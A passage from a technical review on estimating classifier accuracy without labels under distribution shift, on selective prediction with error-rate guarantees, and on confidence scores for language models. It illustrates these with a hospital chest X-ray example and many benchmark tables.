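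Agreement-on-the-line is effective on 20 datasets, average thresholded confidence on 19 and optimal transport with a threshold on 18. Neighbourhood invariance, which checks whether a prediction stays the same when the input changes slightly, is effective on 15 of the 27 datasets where it has a result. None of the other six methods is effective on more than seven datasets.

The contrast is sharpest on ImageNet-V2, where the correlation is 0.993 for average thresholded confidence and 0.260 for the nuclear norm. All four methods that use a network's source accuracy have correlations above 0.95 there, while the best of the other six has 0.845 and the next best 0.357. As in Deng and colleagues' tests on the same images, much of the four methods' success may come from source accuracy, which the benchmark does not test as a separate method.

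### Groups that a shortcut misleads

The three datasets with the lowest average correlations are CheXpert (−0.248), CelebA (0.042) and Waterbirds (0.059). In each, the test data come from a subgroup that earlier studies had found hardest to classify. In CelebA, for example, most blond people in the training photographs are women, so networks learn to use sex as a shortcut for hair colour and label blond men as not blond with high confidence. A network that relies more on this shortcut makes more mistakes without becoming less confident.

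The optimal transport methods rank the networks almost backwards on these groups, probably because they assume that the class mix has not changed. If every test photograph shows a blond man, a network that wrongly labels most of them "not blond" produces a mix of predictions closer to the source mix than a perfect network would, so the methods rate it higher.

A narrow test group does not cause failure by itself. *ODP-Bench* also reports a separate correlation for each of the seven categories in PACS, a collection of objects in four visual styles. These groups are narrow too, but they have no strong shortcut. Five methods that don't need a variety of classes had average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

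How a network is trained also affects these correlations. On PACS, four training procedures designed to cope with shift raised the average correlation of the ten methods from 0.553 to between 0.569 and 0.620. The effect on a single method could be much larger. With Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, the correlation for optimal transport without a threshold rose from 0.498 to 0.804. A hospital that doesn't know how the vendor trained its classifier therefore can't choose a method from benchmark results alone.

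### Why earlier papers reported values above 0.95

Many earlier papers made the task easier by comparing only networks of the same design, whose confidence scores tend to share a scale, and by relying heavily on artificial corruptions.

Deng and colleagues (2025) tested twelve measures. For a single DenseNet on the corrupted ImageNet sets, ten of them had an R² above 0.95. When the measures were used to rank a large pool of networks on ImageNet-V2, only two had a rank correlation above 0.95, and both use source accuracy. The comparison is rough because the images and the statistic differ.

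### How many points the estimates are off

The error of an accuracy estimate, in percentage points, is more useful to the head of department than a correlation. In 2022, Garg and colleagues published these errors for fixed classifiers on a wide range of shifts. The table gives some of their results after temperature scaling on source data. Their threshold method uses entropy in these results, except on the online comments, which have only two classes.

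| Test data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement of two networks | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images, later years | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Online comments | 11.0 | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
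| Entity-13, unseen subpopulations | 21.6 | 21.2 | 20.6 | 6.6 |
| Nonliving-26, familiar subpopulations | 16.1 | 15.6 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| Nonliving-26, unseen subpopulations | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

On the standard shifts, the threshold method's estimates were usually within 5 points of the true accuracy. Garg and colleagues give an error range of 0.4 to 5.8 points in their text, but the method's error on online comments was 7.1 points. Scaling the confidences first greatly improved the simplest method, average confidence, cutting its error on natural ImageNet shifts from 18.1 to 6.0 points.

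The last three rows come from BREEDS, a group of four datasets that combine ImageNet's classes into broader ones. A network might learn the class "dog" from some breeds and then be tested on others. On such unseen subpopulations, the threshold method was off by 6.6 to 18.3 points, and average confidence by 21.6 to 29.9. The hospital could have a similar problem if the vendor's examples of "other disease" included tuberculosis but not lung cancer.

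Garg and colleagues then tested whether labelled data from one kind of shift could correct the estimates on another. Using Living-17, another of the BREEDS datasets, they fitted a line from difference of confidences to true accuracy on shifted images of familiar subpopulations. They applied it to images of unseen ones:

| Method | Mean error on unseen subpopulations |
|---|---|
| Difference of confidences, no fitted line | 24.41 points |
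| Difference of confidences, with fitted line | 13.26 points |
| Average thresholded confidence, no fitted line | 10.22 points |

The fitted line nearly halved the error, but the relationship between confidence and accuracy differed for the new subpopulations. The threshold method did better and used no labelled shifted data, but its error was still twice the 5-point drop the safety officer will accept.

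In later tests, the threshold method did much worse on some shifts. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method's accuracy estimates were off by 0.75 points on ImageNet-V2 but by 41.55 points on Office-31, which contains office objects photographed in three settings. Optimal transport was off by 11.4 points on Office-31. The paper's own method, which learns where in the space of logits the classifier tends to be right, was off by 7.8 points. It was the only method tested whose error stayed below 10 points on every dataset.

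Liu and colleagues also tested classifiers that sort research papers by subject, with newer papers as the live data. Average confidence was off by 1.3 to 3.2 points for three of the four network designs, and by 30.1 points for the fourth on the same papers. The threshold method was off by 20 to 32 points for all four. For one design, the threshold method's estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with true accuracy, but their mean error was 25 points and their R², calculated without a fitted line, was −48.

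### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) report the test closest to the running example. They trained a separate classifier for each of three conditions (fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung) on each of three large public collections of chest X-rays. They then tested every classifier on held-out X-rays from its own collection and on the other two collections.

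Doctors often care less about accuracy than about sensitivity, the share of sick patients the classifier finds, and precision, the share of its positive predictions that are right. Flühmann and colleagues estimated both by correcting positive and negative predictions separately. If a classifier flags 1,000 X-rays and the estimated precision is 70%, it has found about 700 sick patients. The same calculation for the negative predictions gives the number of sick patients it has missed, and every other measure follows from these counts.

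The table shows the mean errors, in percentage points, on X-rays from other collections:

| Measure | Average confidence | Average thresholded confidence | Difference of confidences | Thresholded, separate corrections | Difference, separate corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.8 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Specificity (share of healthy patients cleared) | 10.3 | 7.3 | 7.5 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
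| Sensitivity | 12.4 | 16.0 | 14.6 | 10.5 | 18.8 |
| Precision | 47.6 | 23.6 | 19.2 | 14.8 | 15.5 |
| F1 (combines sensitivity and precision) | 31.4 | 25.4 | 20.1 | 14.0 | 14.6 |

On a classifier's own collection, every method except average confidence came within 0.4 points of the true accuracy and 0.9 points of the true precision. On another collection, even the best precision estimate was off by 14.8 points. Flühmann and colleagues did not report the error from using the source accuracy as the estimate, so it is hard to judge how much the methods' accuracy estimates improve on it.

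A method can estimate accuracy closely and still get precision badly wrong. Suppose a classifier flags 500 of 10,000 X-rays, and 250 of those flags are correct. If the method estimates that 400 are correct, its estimate of precision is 80% instead of 50%. That error of 150 predictions out of 10,000 changes the estimated accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points.

In 2026, Li and colleagues found the same pattern in their classification tasks, which used skin lesion images and corrupted photographs. The best existing methods misestimated accuracy by 4.9 points, sensitivity by 19.4, F1 by 20.6 and precision by 27.3. Their own combination of several estimators, most with a separate correction for each class, reduced the precision error only to 24.1 points.

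### Which shifts broke the X-ray estimates

Public collections differ in many ways at once, so Flühmann and colleagues also created two controlled shifts. For the first, they added white bars to the sides of some X-rays. In the training data, 80% of the images followed the rule that X-rays had bars if they showed fluid and no bars otherwise. They varied this share from 0% to 100% in the test data.

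This is close to Garg and colleagues' example of a mark that sometimes misleads, for which the threshold method is exactly right in theory. On real X-rays, the threshold methods did best but were not exact. As the bars became more misleading, all the estimates fell, but by less than the true performance did, so a monitor like this would detect a decline and underestimate its size. The estimates were too high when the rule failed more often than in training and too low when it failed less often.

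The other controlled shift varied the share of patients with the disease from 5% to 95%; in the original data it was 38%. No method was accurate across the whole range. The estimates based on thresholds and differences of confidences were close to the true accuracy at 38% but became less accurate as the share rose or fell. Average confidence was accurate only at the disease rates where the classifier was well calibrated.

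No single version of the methods worked well for every measure under this shift. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same when only the disease rate changes, and methods that worked directly from their values on the source data estimated them well. Separate corrections for positive and negative predictions did better on precision and F1, which do change, but the errors were still high. Flühmann and colleagues recommend that hospitals also identify what kind of shift has occurred. A hospital that knows its disease rate has changed could then use a method designed for label shift.

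Some results on choosing between chest X-ray classifiers are more encouraging. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranks six foundation models under three shifts between hospitals, with a rank correlation of up to 0.943. With six models, that means only two neighbours in the ranking are swapped. A random order would do at least as well less than 1% of the time. But 0.943 is the best of several results, and six models are few compared with the 30 networks in the CheXpert test, where most methods failed.

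### One classifier on many datasets, or many classifiers on one

Deng and colleagues compared twelve measures on both tasks. For one classifier on many test sets, the nuclear norm was the most consistent, with an R² between 0.964 and 0.995 in all 16 combinations of network and image collection. The R² for average thresholded confidence ranged from 0.409 to 0.991. It was highest on corruptions that use scene depth to imitate fog and camera focus, and lowest for ConvNeXt on the ordinary corrupted images.

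These R² values come mostly from artificially corrupted data. In Deng and colleagues' plots, the natural test sets also lay close to the line fitted for the nuclear norm, but not to the lines fitted for some other measures. This evidence is useful, but it comes from only a handful of natural sets for each collection.

For ranking many networks on the same test set, the nuclear norm had the highest average rank correlation, 0.883, compared with 0.760 for average thresholded confidence. But average thresholded confidence ranked the networks better on seven of the thirteen test sets, usually by a small margin. Its average was lower mainly because of a few very poor results, including 0.220 on noisy CIFAR-10 images and 0.111 on Camelyon17, where the nuclear norm had 0.939 and 0.772.

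Measures based only on how evenly predictions spread over the classes varied most in performance between the two tasks. One of them, the entropy of the average prediction, had an average R² of 0.951 for single networks on CIFAR-10, but its correlation was −0.554 when it ranked many networks on ImageNet-A. It also failed when Deng and colleagues made some classes much rarer than others. Average confidence and difference of confidences still tracked accuracy even when the rarest class was a tenth as common as the most common one. These simpler scores may be safer than the benchmark's best performer for a hospital where one diagnosis dominates.

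### What recurs, and what depends on the test

Different research groups, working with different data, have found that estimation methods do worse when the live data contain groups that the source data lack or misrepresent, such as new subpopulations or patients for whom a shortcut fails. They have also found that estimates based on average confidence tend to be too high after a shift. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* uses optimal transport theory to trace this bias to changes in the mix of predicted classes.

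Average thresholded confidence usually beats difference of confidences, though the research-paper classifiers are a clear exception. In Li and colleagues' classification tests, average thresholded confidence misestimated accuracy by a mean of 4.4 points, compared with 10.4 for difference of confidences. The ranking among the best methods is much less consistent. Li and colleagues' own method, FRAP, which uses a foundation model as a second opinion, had the lowest average error in their tests but came first on only 6 of 18 datasets.

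Results can depend heavily on which networks are tested. ODP-Bench and Deng and colleagues both measured rank correlation on several of the same test sets, but with different networks. For ImageNet, ODP-Bench used 109 networks from a standard software library, while Deng and colleagues used up to 270, including many that match images to text. For CIFAR-10, they used 57 and 65 networks.

| Test data | Nuclear norm, smaller pool | Nuclear norm, larger pool | Thresholded confidence, smaller pool | Thresholded confidence, larger pool |
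|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.260 | 0.939 | 0.993 | 0.994 |
| ImageNet sketches | 0.500 | 0.975 | 0.961 | 0.981 |
| ImageNet-R, artistic renditions | 0.325 | 0.942 | 0.742 | 0.950 |
| ImageNet-A, difficult photographs | 0.135 | 0.839 | 0.503 | 0.828 |
| CIFAR-10.1, newly collected photographs | 0.526 | 0.879 | 0.717 | 0.992 |

Every correlation is higher in the larger pool. This could be because the accuracies range more widely or because the networks have more similar scales of confidence, but the published results don't show which explanation is right. Deng and colleagues also developed the nuclear norm method, while ODP-Bench does not promote a method of its own. Both results could be right, but a hospital can't tell from them how the nuclear norm would rank the classifiers it is considering.

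The statistic matters too, because a buyer needs the best classifiers in the right order and has little interest in the worst. An appendix to *ODP-Bench* therefore looks separately at the networks that a method places in its top tenth, or its top ten if there are fewer than 100 networks:

| Method and test data | Rank correlation, all networks | Share of predicted top networks that belong there | Rank correlation within the predicted top |
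|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix norm, ImageNet-A | 0.417 | 82% | 0.927 |
| Average thresholded confidence, part of NICO++ | 0.952 | 80% | 0.455 |

The matrix norm, which measures how concentrated the predictions are, has a poor overall correlation with accuracy on ImageNet-A because it misorders the many networks that do badly there. Yet it finds most of the best networks and ranks them well. Average thresholded confidence has an excellent overall correlation on NICO++ but is much less reliable at ordering the ten networks it scores highest. These are single examples with about ten networks each, so the exact values could easily change. Even so, a hospital that used only the overall correlation would choose the wrong method for picking the best network on ImageNet-A, and would trust the top of the ranking too much on NICO++.

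## Selective prediction, where only high-scoring answers are kept

In selective prediction, a hospital can accept a classifier's high-scoring predictions and send the other X-rays to a radiologist. The idea goes back to work on character recognition in the 1950s. A good ranking of predictions by score keeps most errors from reaching patients, but the hospital needs more than a ranking to estimate in advance how many will get through.

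### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of inputs the classifier answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. For a score *S* and a threshold *t*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use definitions that amount to

coverage = P(*S* ≥ *t*)

selective risk = P(wrong and *S* ≥ *t*) / P(*S* ≥ *t*)

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes. Here are ten invented X-rays, sorted by a two-class classifier's confidence. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk if the hospital accepts that X-ray and all those above it.

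| Confidence | Prediction | Coverage | Selective risk | Confidence at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% | 0.91 |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% | 0.85 |
| 0.95 | right | 30% | 0% | 0.81 |
| 0.92 | wrong | 40% | 25.0% | 0.77 |
| 0.88 | right | 50% | 20.0% | 0.73 |
| 0.85 | right | 60% | 16.7% | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | right | 70% | 14.3% | 0.67 |
| 0.74 | right | 80% | 12.5% | 0.63 |
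| 0.66 | wrong | 90% | 22.2% | 0.58 |
| 0.58 | right | 100% | 20.0% | 0.54 |

Accepting fewer predictions can increase the selective risk. At 40% coverage it is 25%, higher than if the hospital accepted everything, because one of the four accepted predictions is wrong despite its high score. If the hospital tolerates 15% errors, coverages of 10% to 30% and 70% to 80% are within the limit, and it should choose 80% to save the radiologist the most work.

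To summarise the curve in one number, *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) averages the selective risk over all the rows, which gives 13.1% here. A perfect ranking would put both mistakes last and average 3.1%. The 10-point difference comes from ranking the mistakes too high.

### Rescaling the scores moves the threshold, not the curve

The last column shows the confidences after temperature scaling with a temperature of 2. The order is the same, so accepting the top one, the top two and so on gives the hospital the same errors as before. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves that any strictly increasing transformation of the confidences leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged.

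After scaling, however, a fixed threshold selects a different point on the curve. At a threshold of 0.70, the hospital used to accept eight X-rays with a selective risk of 12.5%. It now accepts six, with a risk of 16.7%, and would have to lower the threshold to 0.60 to accept the original eight. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) reports an extreme case. Recalibration lowered a language model's highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, just below the 0.90 threshold, and the share of accepted answers fell from 73% to zero.

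With more than two classes, temperature scaling can slightly change the order of the scores. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) found in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that on CIFAR-100 it improved calibration but hardly changed selective performance. Isotonic regression, the step function described earlier, gives many predictions the same score, which leaves fewer thresholds to choose from. In Shen's tests, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3.

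A hospital gains little from calibration if it only wants to send the doubtful X-rays to a radiologist. But if it sets the threshold at 0.90 and expects at most 10% errors, the scores have to be calibrated on the live X-rays it accepts.

### What limits a selective classifier

Rabanser and Papernot measure how far a classifier falls short of a perfect ranking of its own answers. If the classifier is right 80% of the time, a perfect ranking leaves no errors among the kept answers up to 80% coverage, and at 90% coverage the selective risk, or error rate among kept answers, is 11.1%. They attribute the shortfall to five sources: labels that nobody could predict from the input, a classifier worse than the best possible one, a poor ranking, small samples, and a remaining group that includes imperfect training and distribution shift.

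These sources are better read as a list of causes than as amounts of error that can be added together. The formula for the second source gives zero for any two-class classifier that always predicts class 1, however often it is wrong.

In experiments on CIFAR-100, averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most, because it reordered the predictions. The gap widened as image corruption became more severe, and on tissue images from a different hospital. Rabanser and Papernot also suggest using labelled data to check whether the ranking can be improved, by training a second model to predict which answers are wrong. If the second model predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the ranking can still be improved.

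### Promising an error rate

Choosing a score threshold at which fewer than 5% of the accepted source predictions are wrong can fail to keep the true error rate below 5%. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, tested this method on artificial data with 200 labelled examples, and the true error rate exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials. An observed rate just under the limit often comes from a true rate above it, and searching many thresholds favours those whose observed error rates are low by chance.

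Geifman and El-Yaniv's method from 2017 leaves a safety margin. The user chooses a target error rate and a tolerated probability of failure, δ. The method then takes three steps:

1. Sort the labelled source examples by score.
2. Try a threshold in the middle, then move halfway up or down depending on the result. With 1,000 examples this takes ten tries.
3. At each threshold, count the accepted examples and the mistakes among them, and compute an upper limit *b* on the true error rate. The limit is the value at which so few mistakes would occur with probability only δ/10. The threshold passes if *b* is below the target.

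On the hospital's validation data, the classifier is wrong on 55 of the 500 X-rays with a confidence above 0.90, an error rate of 11%. With δ = 5% divided by ten, the upper limit on the true error rate is about 15%. Dividing by ten isn't quite enough, because the labels determine which ten thresholds the search tests. Shen and Zhou and Wang divide δ by the number of all candidate thresholds. With 1,000 candidates, the limit rises to about 17%.

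Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on ImageNet with δ = 0.1%. For a ResNet-50 network and a target error rate of 5%, the method accepted 48.8% of the test images, and the network got 4.7% of those wrong. With a target of 10%, coverage rose to 65.0% and the error rate to 9.9%.

Such guarantees need a fair number of labels. Zhou and Wang calculate that with 200 labelled examples and δ = 10%, even a classifier that makes no errors needs 73 accepted examples to guarantee an error rate of at most 10%, and 149 to guarantee at most 5%.

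### Conformal labelling

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, introduced conformal labelling, which compares each new prediction with the classifier's known mistakes. It works as follows:

1. From *n* labelled examples, keep the *n*<sub>0</sub> that the classifier got wrong.
2. Give each of the *m* unlabelled predictions a p-value, which is roughly the share of known mistakes that have a higher confidence. A small p-value means that few known mistakes were so confident.
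3. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest. Find the largest *j* for which the *j*-th p-value is at most α · (*j*/*m*) · (*n* + 1)/(*n*<sub>0</sub> + 1), and accept the first *j* predictions. Here α is the target error rate.

The third step estimates how many accepted predictions are wrong. Suppose the classifier got 200 of 1,000 labelled X-rays wrong, and 48 of those mistakes, or 24%, were above a certain confidence. If 10,000 new X-rays come from the same distribution, about 2,000 predictions will be wrong, and about 480 of those will be above that confidence. If 5,000 predictions in total are above it, their estimated error rate is 9.6%. With a target of 10%, the method accepts at least these 5,000.

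Huang and colleagues proved that the expected share of wrong answers among those accepted is at most the target, α. This bound applies to the average over many repetitions, so the error rate in a single run can exceed it. In one test with a language model, 1,000 labelled examples and a target of 10%, the error rate was above the target in 48% of runs, but below 11.5% in nine runs out of ten. With only ten labelled examples, it was below 21.4% in nine runs out of ten.

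Conformal labelling often accepts more answers than the 2017 method. On ImageNet, with the DenseNet-161 network and a target error rate of 10%, it accepted 72.8% of images with an error rate of 9.98%. The older method, set to allow a 20% chance of exceeding the target, accepted 66.1% with an error rate of 7.7%. Part of the difference comes from conformal labelling's weaker guarantee, since the older method limits the error rate in most individual runs. Neither method guarantees the limit for every subgroup. On a test with questions from many subjects, conformal labelling met the target overall but exceeded it on questions about machine learning.

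### Why the guarantee needs exchangeable data

Labelled and live examples are exchangeable if shuffling them together would not change the probability of any sequence, as is the case for independent draws from one distribution. Mistakes on the labelled examples are then a fair guide to mistakes on the live ones. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, derive a similar guarantee from exchangeability alone for errors that vary in size, such as the error in a forecast of how long a patient will stay in hospital.

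Huang and colleagues label a random sample from the same pool of data they want to classify, which makes the labelled and unlabelled data exchangeable. A hospital that relies on the vendor's validation X-rays cannot assume that those X-rays are exchangeable with its own.

To see what happens without it, Huang and colleagues calibrated the method on ordinary ImageNet images and applied it to brightened ones from ImageNet-C, the corrupted version. The target was 10%:

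| Test images | Accuracy on all images | Wrong among accepted | Correct predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.3% | 9.9% | 79.6% |
| Brightness, level 1 | 69.0% | 11.7% | 81.4% |
| Brightness, level 3 | 64.2% | 11.7% | 78.1% |
| Brightness, level 5 | 52.8% | 11.8% | 72.1% |

The error rate exceeded the target at the mildest level and then barely changed, although overall accuracy fell by 20 points. Huang and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to moderate shift. The network's confidence scores helped the method reject many of the new mistakes. Coverage fell from about 65% to 43%, based on the figures in the table. If mistakes on the brightest images had been as confident as those on ordinary ones, about 17.7% of the accepted answers would have been wrong. Brightness is only one of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, and a shift that leaves confidence high could raise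 the error rate much more.

Under covariate shift, weights like those described earlier can restore the guarantee, and Bai and Jin extend their method this way, but the weights are hard to know. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) prove that when the weights are unknown, no procedure can certify both a maximum error rate and a minimum coverage for every covariate shift, even if the weights are bounded and data are plentiful. In 1,024 artificial settings, their method certified 583 when it had the exact weights and 8 when it had to estimate them. None of the certificates was false in either case.

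Exchangeability also commonly fails when the live data contain new groups. Zhou and Wang created six artificial groups that differed in how common errors were and how well the score detected them. They set thresholds with an exact binomial limit like the one above, for a maximum error rate of 10%. When all six groups appeared in both the labelled and the test data, no trial exceeded that rate. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, 27% of trials exceeded it.

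The same problem appeared in a detector of AI-generated images, with the images grouped by the program that made them. At a single threshold meant to keep errors below 20%, the share of fakes among accepted images was at most 2% for two of the programs and between 23% and 30% for two others. Using the strictest threshold any group required mostly solved the problem in the artificial test, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%.

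### Stable coverage can hide a rise in errors

In Zhou and Wang's artificial test, coverage averaged 64% with familiar groups and 62% with new ones, a difference too small to be much of a warning. This matters for accuracy estimation because average thresholded confidence uses a selective classifier's coverage on live data as its estimate of accuracy.

Suppose a second hospital uses the X-ray classifier with the threshold of 0.70 from the earlier example. Its scanner produces images that the classifier reads with the usual confidence but more often gets wrong:

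| | Validation | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Accepted | 800 (80%) | 8,000 (80%) |
| Wrong among accepted | 130 (16.25%) | 2,600 (32.5%) |
| Wrong among rejected | 70 (35%) | 700 (35%) |
| Estimated accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| True accuracy | 80% | 67% |

Errors among accepted X-rays have doubled, while coverage and the accuracy estimate have not changed. Unlabelled data can be used to measure coverage, but not the error rate on either side of the threshold. Selection also now barely reduces errors at the second hospital, where the error rate is 32.5% among accepted predictions and would be 33% if every prediction were accepted.

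Real models can stay confident when their inputs degrade or change. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), Google's Gemini received a third of the usual frames from each video, and its confidence changed only modestly. In *Beyond Accuracy*, networks pretrained on satellite images kept nearly the same confidence as corruption altered their internal representation of an image. Confident errors on strongly altered images made up about 14% of their predictions, compared with 6% for networks pretrained on ordinary photographs. Shen took confidence thresholds chosen on school science questions and applied them to questions designed to exploit common misconceptions. One language model still answered 96% of them, and half of its answers were wrong, although the error limit was 20%.

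### When only rejected cases get labels

Selective prediction produces some labels, because a radiologist reads every rejected X-ray. At the second hospital, the radiologist would find that the classifier was wrong on 700 of the 2,000 rejected X-rays, or 35%. This is the same rate as in validation, so both the coverage and the new labels would suggest that nothing had changed.

The hospital knows that 1,300 of the rejected predictions were right, but this doesn't directly show how many of the 8,000 accepted ones were. Without further assumptions, overall accuracy could be anything from 13% to 93%. Treating the rejected X-rays as a fair sample of all the X-rays is misleading even without a shift. On the validation data, it would give an accuracy of 65% instead of 80%.

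Lenders and courts have the reverse problem, known as selective labels, in which their decisions determine which outcomes they see. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where judges learn whether a defendant reoffends only if they release the defendant. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes a medical version, in which treatment decisions after a cardiac arrest determine which patients have an observed recovery outcome. Testing a model only on those patients can give a biased result.

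Statistical corrections exist, but they fail when a fixed threshold decides which cases get labelled. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) recovers a model's performance under two assumptions. Among cases with the same recorded information, whether a case gets a label must be unrelated to what the label is. Every kind of case must also have some chance of getting a label. A threshold on the score can satisfy the first assumption but breaks the second, because an X-ray with confidence 0.95 never goes to the radiologist and so never gets a label. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for covariate shift and selective labelling together. On intensive-care records, their estimates were closer to the truth than those of methods that handle only one. Such a correction still needs labelled cases that resemble the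 unlabelled ones.

A hospital has to send some of the predictions it would normally accept for review in order to learn about them. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies classifiers that get feedback only when they abstain, and proves that a trade-off between mistakes and extra abstentions is unavoidable. Over *T* cases, its methods make at most about *T*<sup>μ</sup> mistakes and roughly *T*<sup>1−μ</sup> extra abstentions, where the user chooses μ between 0 and 1. With 10,000 X-rays and μ = 0.5, both numbers are on the order of 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

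Checking a random sample of the kept answers is simpler. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a literature review, used a language model to screen papers and first checked the model's less certain decisions by hand. The review then checked a random 90 of the papers the model had confidently rejected, found none that belonged in the review, and accepted the remaining confident rejections. With none found in 90, the true rate of wrong rejections could still be as high as 3.3%, at 95% confidence.

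A radiologist who read a random 2% of the second hospital's accepted X-rays would check 160 images. About 26 of the predictions would be wrong at the validated error rate, and about 52 at the new rate.

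## Confidence scores from language models

Unlike a classifier, which chooses from a fixed list of classes, a language model writes free text. Suppose the hospital also lets staff ask a language model about drug doses, and the head of department again wants to know what share of last month's answers were right. The model has no softmax output that gives the probability of each possible answer, and someone has to decide what counts as a right answer.

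### Who decides what is correct

Researchers usually decide whether a language model's answer is correct with a grader, a program that compares the answer with a reference answer. Some graders count shared words, some compare numerical representations of the two texts, and some use a second language model as the judge. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) tested eight confidence scores with seven graders, on four datasets and four models, and found that changing only the grader changed which score performed best.

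The main cause was answer length. If the reference is "10 mg" and the model correctly writes a full sentence about the dose, a grader that penalises extra words may mark the answer wrong. A score that multiplies token probabilities also gives long answers low values, so the low score appears to be a correct warning of an error. Santilli and colleagues proved that grading errors unrelated to the score only pull its AUROC towards 0.5, while errors related to it favour some scores over others. Answer length alone was a competitive score under several of the common graders, but it came last when language models were the judges. Those judges also agreed best with human labels on 450 answers.

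Grading errors also distort measured accuracy. If a grader rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, a true accuracy of 80% becomes a measured accuracy of 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 5% = 73%. A perfect estimate of the true accuracy would then look seven points too high.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, a softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole text. If every token has probability 0.9, a text of 5 tokens has probability 0.59 and one of 20 tokens has 0.12. Researchers therefore often use the geometric mean, which is 0.9 in both cases:

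length-normalised probability = (*p*<sub>1</sub> · *p*<sub>2</sub> · … · *p*<sub>L</sub>)<sup>1/L</sup>

This still measures how likely the wording is. If the model gives "10 mg" and "ten milligrams" a probability of 0.45 each, neither looks likely, although the model gives that dose a combined probability of 0.9.

### Stated confidence

The simplest alternative is to ask the model for the probability that its answer is right, which works even when the vendor hides the token probabilities. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, did this with 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all of which now have successors. The 200 multiple-choice questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. Some of the results:

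| | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 8.6 points |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 6.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 6.9 points |
| One person with internet access | 70.5% | 5.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 19.8 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 34.4 points |

This is mainly a test of calibration, but it also bears on estimating the accuracy of a batch. The "calibration gap" that ffrench-Constant and colleagues report is average confidence minus accuracy, which is the error from using average confidence to estimate accuracy. It cannot exceed the ECE, so for Claude Opus 4.6 it was at most about 7 points on these questions. The gap differed between types of question, so it can change if the mix of questions changes. On the unknowable questions, for example, the stronger models mostly stated 25% confidence, the value for a blind guess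 among four options, but were right much more often than that.

Stated confidence also depends on how the prompt is worded. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models the same 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, but these figures are imprecise because the models made only nine and eight errors. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers again with equivalent prompts, the scores moved by 4 to 8 points on average. A hospital that reworded its prompt could therefore see average confidence change while accuracy stayed the same.

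### Agreement among repeated answers

Language models choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Self-consistency is the share of repeated answers that match the original one. For free text, a small additional model usually decides whether two answers mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, a related score, is the entropy of the answers after they are grouped by meaning.

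Comparing a language model's repeated answers to the same question resembles counting how often separately trained classifiers disagree, but the answers all come from one model, which may repeat the same mistake every time. Ten answers to every question also cost about ten times as much as one.

### Trained predictors of correctness

The last kind of signal comes from a second model, usually much smaller, that learns from graded answers to predict whether a new answer is right. Its input can be the question, the answer, other scores or the language model's internal state.

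When a vendor reveals only the text, developers can compute features from it with a model of their own. In *Trust in One Round*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) pass the question and answer through BERT, an older, freely available network. They measure how smoothly BERT's internal representation changes from token to token and train decision trees on 70 such features, optionally adding a representation of the text's meaning. The features describe how BERT processes the finished text, so they cannot directly measure what happened inside the model that wrote it, although the method is motivated by the idea that uncertainty disturbs a language model's internal computation. Yang and colleagues test how well the scores rank answers, which gives little information about the accuracy of a month's answers.

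### Do trained predictors learn which questions are easy?

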